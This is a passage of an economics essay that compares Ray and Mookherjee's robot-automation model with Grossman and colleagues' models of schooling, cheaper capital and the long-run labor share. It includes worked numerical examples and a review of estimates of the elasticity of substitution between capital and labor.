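Labor can keep a positive share even if no new tasks appear and machines eventually do all the old ones. For this to happen, the tasks not yet automated must be hard to replace with the output of the automated ones, and automation must be slow enough. Ray and Mookherjee point to a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) in which automation proceeds at a given rate and lowers the labor share, while Baumol's cost disease raises it. The share stays positive if the second effect is strong enough.

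Acemoglu and Restrepo's production function can be used to work out the required pace. Suppose that people are equally productive in every task and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Let K be capital per worker and u the fraction of tasks that machines cannot yet do. The ratio of labor income to capital income is then

K · (u/(1 − u))².

The table compares two paths along which u goes to zero as capital accumulates.

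| Capital per worker (K) | Slow automation: tasks left to people | Labor share | Fast automation: tasks left to people | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When automation is slow, people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, but the other tasks depend on these, so firms pay more and more for them. The labor share survives in the long run if u shrinks no more than half as fast as capital per worker grows. For example, if capital per worker grows by 4 percent a year, u can halve about every 35 years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one or more, the labor share vanishes however slowly automation proceeds.

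Such a delay cannot happen in Ray and Mookherjee's main model, because saving eventually makes robots worth using in every growing sector. It would require an obstacle that saving cannot remove, such as not yet knowing how to build the machines.

Some recent projections for particular technologies show rapid adoption. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, software that interprets images, using American data and estimates of falling computing costs. It projects that firms employing 60 percent of workers will have automated with it by 2035. In the model, the labor share first falls and then recovers because AI becomes harder to substitute for the remaining labor. But the 60 percent counts everyone who works at an adopting firm, including people whose tasks don't involve images, so u could shrink much more slowly.

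## Education, cheaper capital and balanced growth in Grossman's models

In Ray and Mookherjee's main model, production methods never change. Grossman's models start from the fact that capital goods keep getting cheaper and better, which is called capital-embodied technical change because the progress arrives in new equipment. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017) report in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* that the quality-adjusted price of American equipment fell by 3.8 percent a year relative to consumer goods between 1947 and 2013. Standard growth theory has trouble explaining why the labor share barely moved for most of that time.

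### Uzawa's theorem

In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that when capital keeps improving, growth can be balanced only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is exactly one.

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, and a dollar of investment buys 2 percent more productive capacity each year. In balanced growth, the value of the capital stock grows as fast as output, so the effective quantity of capital grows by 5 percent. Output growth is the average of the growth rates of effective capital and effective labor, weighted by their shares of income. If capital receives a third of income, effective labor must grow by 2 percent, which is 3 percentage points slower than effective capital. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, capital income then falls by about 3 percent a year relative to wages, so the shares cannot be constant.

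Education that only adds to effective labor does not narrow the gap between the growth rates of effective capital and effective labor. Suppose it raises the growth of effective labor from 2 percent to 3. Output growth then rises to 4 percent, investment keeps up with output, and effective capital grows by 6 percent, so the gap is still 3 points. Grossman and colleagues prove that this holds whenever skill is treated simply as more labor, as in the older models that Ray and Mookherjee also reject.

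### Schooling that raises the demand for capital

If the shares are to stay constant while capital improves, the economy has to satisfy

(1 − σ) · γ_K = σ · (F_L/F_K) · [∂(F_s/F_L)/∂K] · ṡ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, γ_K is the rate at which capital becomes cheaper or more productive, and ṡ is the increase in schooling over time. F_K, F_L and F_s are the amounts that one more unit of capital, labor or schooling adds to output. If σ is below one, the left side is positive and measures how strongly better capital pushes the capital share down. The right side measures how strongly schooling pushes it back up. It is positive only if schooling keeps rising and if additional capital makes schooling more valuable relative to raw labor. The latter property is capital-skill complementarity. If skill is just more labor, a new machine raises the value of both in the same proportion,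 and the right side is zero.

Grossman and colleagues suggest thinking of each worker as supplying brains and brawn. Brains and machines together perform one task, and neither is a good substitute for the other. Brawn performs a second task, and the two tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. As machines become cheaper and more plentiful, brains become relatively scarce, so schooling pays better and people stay in school longer. Better-educated workers can make use of more machines, which stops the capital share from falling.

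They build this mechanism into two simple economies. In one, people choose what fraction of their lives to spend in school. In the other, they choose between production work and training as managers, who make workers and their equipment more productive. Cheaper capital raises managers' pay relative to workers', so more people train until lifetime earnings in the two occupations are equal again. Ray and Mookherjee argue that the return to training can disappear as more people make this same career move. In Grossman's version, the return persists because each improvement in capital increases demand for managers.

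The opposing effects on the capital share cancel out ("a dead heat", in the paper's words) only for a particular class of production functions. Grossman and colleagues show that this class is essentially necessary for balanced growth. They acknowledge that this is a knife-edge condition, but argue that growth theorists already accept similar restrictions on preferences. That is a fair response to other theorists, but it doesn't explain why actual technology should have this form.

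### Why slower progress lowers the labor share

Lives in the 2017 model last only an instant, so interest rates don't affect schooling, and the labor share depends only on the production function. Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares*, give people longer lives. Output is

Y = F(e^(−ah)·A·K, e^(bh)·B·L)

where K is capital, L is labor, A and B are the productivity of each, h is the human capital of a worker, and a and b are positive constants. The first term seems to imply that schooling makes machines worse. But the function can be rewritten in the form of brains and brawn, in which more schooling always makes machines more productive.

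People begin life in full-time school and leave when their human capital reaches a threshold h*, which satisfies

r + ν − g = w′(h*)/w(h*).

The right side is the percentage by which one more year of study would raise the wage w. The left side is the return needed to justify that year, which is the interest rate r plus the risk of death ν minus the growth g of wages at a given level of schooling. Because capital keeps improving, the schooling threshold rises by γ_K/a each year, so workers keep studying part-time after they leave school.

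In the long run, the capital share θ satisfies the paper's equation (18):

θ/(1 − θ) = (b − λ)/a − [(η − 1)(γ_L + γ_K(b − λ)/a) − λ + ν + ρ]/(a − γ_K)

Here λ is the birth rate, ρ is the rate at which families discount the future, and γ_L is the rate of progress that makes labor more productive. The parameter η measures how reluctant families are to shift consumption between periods. For illustration only, let a = 0.12, b = 0.14, λ = ν = 0.02, ρ = 0.03 and η = 2.

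| Progress in capital (γ_K) | Progress in labor (γ_L) | Growth of income per head | Interest rate | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 71.4% |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 64.7% |

In the first row, (b − λ)/a is 1, and the fraction subtracted from it is 0.06/0.10. That leaves 0.4 units of capital income per unit of labor income, so the labor share is 1/1.4.

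Slower progress of either kind lowers the labor share. When progress in labor stops, the interest rate drops by 2 points, while wage growth at a given level of schooling drops by only 0.8 points. People therefore stay in school until another year would raise their wage by only 8 percent, rather than 9.2 percent. They end up with more skill at any given level of technology, which raises the demand for capital and therefore the capital share.

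This result depends on η being above one, which Grossman and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier estimates. If η were one, the labor share would be the same in the first two rows. The result also depends on the interest rate responding to growth. If a small region borrows at a world interest rate of 9 percent, the same slowdown in labor progress raises its labor share from 71.4 to 76.9 percent. Comparing fast-growing and slow-growing regions within one country could therefore seem to contradict the theory even if it is correct.

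Estimates of the size of the effect became more cautious over time. *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share*, a 2017 working paper, concluded that a one-point slowdown in income growth could explain half to all of the fall in the American labor share. In the 2021 article, Grossman and colleagues report that a one-point slowdown in productivity growth raises the capital share by "several percentage points" in plausible calibrations, which they call a possible partial explanation of the labor share's decline. They also cite Charpe, Bridji and McAdam (2020), who found that the labor share and income growth moved together over long cycles in the United States, Britain and France. This fits the theory, but many other forces could produce the same correlation.

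### Can education keep up?

Ray and Mookherjee answer with Proposition 4, which assumes that the cost of each further gain in skill within an occupation eventually rises without limit. Existing skill can make later training cheaper only by a bounded amount, and people who change occupation can't start at an arbitrarily high level. If the other conditions of Theorem 1 hold, the labor share still goes to zero.

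The proof depends on whether the price of a task rises without limit. If it does, nearly all spending on the task goes to robots, because self-replication keeps them cheap. If the price stays bounded, so does the benefit of one more unit of skill, while the cost of that unit keeps rising, so people eventually stop learning.

Learning never becomes harder in this way in the 2021 Grossman model, because a year of study adds as much to h for an expert as for a beginner. Balanced growth requires h to rise forever. In the first row of the table, people spend about two years longer in full-time school than those born a decade earlier, whereas average schooling among Americans born between 1876 and 1982 rose by less than a year per decade. The labor force in the example also shrinks by about 28 percent per century relative to the population, because people start work later and later. Different parameters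 would slow these trends but not end them.

Grossman and colleagues keep lifespans from limiting education by assuming that the risk of death is the same at every age, so some people live long enough to finish even a very long education. They acknowledge that a realistic limit on life would probably threaten balanced growth. Ray and Mookherjee's assumption on this point is more plausible for the very long run, although the limit can be far off, since schooling has risen for a century.

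Robots in Ray and Mookherjee's model can replace a person in a task, however skilled that person is, whereas Grossman's models have no task-by-task replacement, and capital raises the value of skill. The brawn in their production function receives a fixed fraction a/(a + b) of income, which is 46 percent with the numbers above. The labor share can't fall below that, however much capital people accumulate. Grossman and colleagues expect their mechanism to matter for automation too, because skilled workers operate the robots that replace less-skilled workers. But if robots could also do the work of the operators and the brawn, the labor share would no longer have a guaranteed minimum above zero.

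The labor share falls for opposite reasons in the two theories. In the Grossman model, a slowdown leads people to acquire more skill relative to technology, so effective labor becomes abundant compared with effective capital. Labor's share of income then falls because the elasticity of substitution is below one. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, capital accumulates faster than human labor, but robots prevent people from benefiting from their scarcity.

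### Two readings of the same evidence

Ray and Mookherjee, like Grossman, have to address Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014). *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* traced about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods. Its data cover companies in 59 countries between 1975 and 2012. The labor share trended downward in 42 of those countries and fell by about 5 percentage points globally.

Karabarbounis and Neiman found that, over the long run, the labor share fell more in countries where the price of investment goods fell more. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 1.25. The relative price of investment goods fell by about 25 percent worldwide. If capital starts with about 40 percent of income, that would lower the labor share by roughly 0.40 × 0.25 × (1.25 − 1), or 2.5 points, which is half of the total fall.

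Ray and Mookherjee accept the link between cheaper capital and the labor share but would attribute it to robots taking over tasks rather than to a high elasticity within each industry. Karabarbounis and Neiman also found elasticities above one when they compared the same industries across countries, so shifts between industries can't fully explain the link. Ray and Mookherjee's mechanism can operate within an industry, but they don't test it against these data.

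Grossman and colleagues question the estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. When capital becomes cheaper, people get more schooling, which raises the capital share. Researchers who leave out schooling will attribute this increase to easy substitution. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.8, the capital share is 40 percent and the rental price of capital falls by 10 percent. The capital share should then fall by 0.8 percentage points. If additional schooling raises it by 1.8 points at the same time, the net increase is 1 point, and a researcher who ignores schooling will infer an elasticity of 1.25.

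This criticism applies to the main estimate, but Karabarbounis and Neiman checked whether changes in skill could explain their result. They used industry data from 14 developed economies, controlled for the amount of skilled or unskilled labor relative to capital, and still obtained an average elasticity of 1.26. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the check leaves out the poorer countries in the main sample and can miss additional schooling within its few broad skill groups.

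Other estimates are mostly lower. A 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko put the elasticity between 0.4 and 0.6, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Glover and Short (2019) used Karabarbounis and Neiman's data on labor shares and investment prices and found an elasticity near or below one. They concluded that more capital per worker cannot explain the global decline in labor's share.

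In the largest review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it dropped to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method. One of these choices is to use differences between countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman do for their main estimate. On balance, the evidence is therefore against an elasticity above one for capital as a whole.

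Two newer studies suggest that a single elasticity may be the wrong thing to look for. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates traditional capital from information technology and intellectual property, such as software. Traditional capital complements labor, while the newer kinds replace it and largely explain the decline in the labor share. The elasticity for all capital together is below one but rising. Jerbashian's 2024 draft used data from nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. The division between traditional and newer capital resembles the one between machine capital and robot services. It is probably the best support so far for Ray and Mookherjee's reading, though it doesn't show that the newer capital can reproduce itself without people.

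Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, finds that the materials, services and imports firms buy from outside displace labor more than they displace capital. Omitting these inputs can explain much of the historical disagreement about the elasticity. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, firms buy robot services from a separate sector, so a study that counts only the capital a firm owns would miss those services too.

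### Automation and better machines

Balanced growth with improving capital doesn't have to depend on schooling. The labor share can also stay constant if automation and Baumol's cost disease offset each other, as in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) distinguish advances in capital that let machines take over more tasks from those that make machines better at the tasks they already do.

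Automation raises the capital share, but better machines lower it if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In that case, when computers become twice as fast, calculations become so cheap that firms spend less on them in total, and a larger share of their spending goes to the tasks that still need people.

In the task model from the previous section, suppose that people and machines each do half the tasks, the elasticity between tasks is one half and the labor share is 50 percent. If every machine becomes twice as productive and the number of machines per worker stays the same, the labor share rises to 67 percent. If machines then take over more tasks, until people do only 41 percent of all tasks, the labor share returns to 50 percent. Jones and Liu show that automation and improvements in existing machines can offset each other in this way and keep growth balanced, even though all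 the progress comes through capital. The labor share falls if automation outpaces those improvements and rises if it lags behind them.
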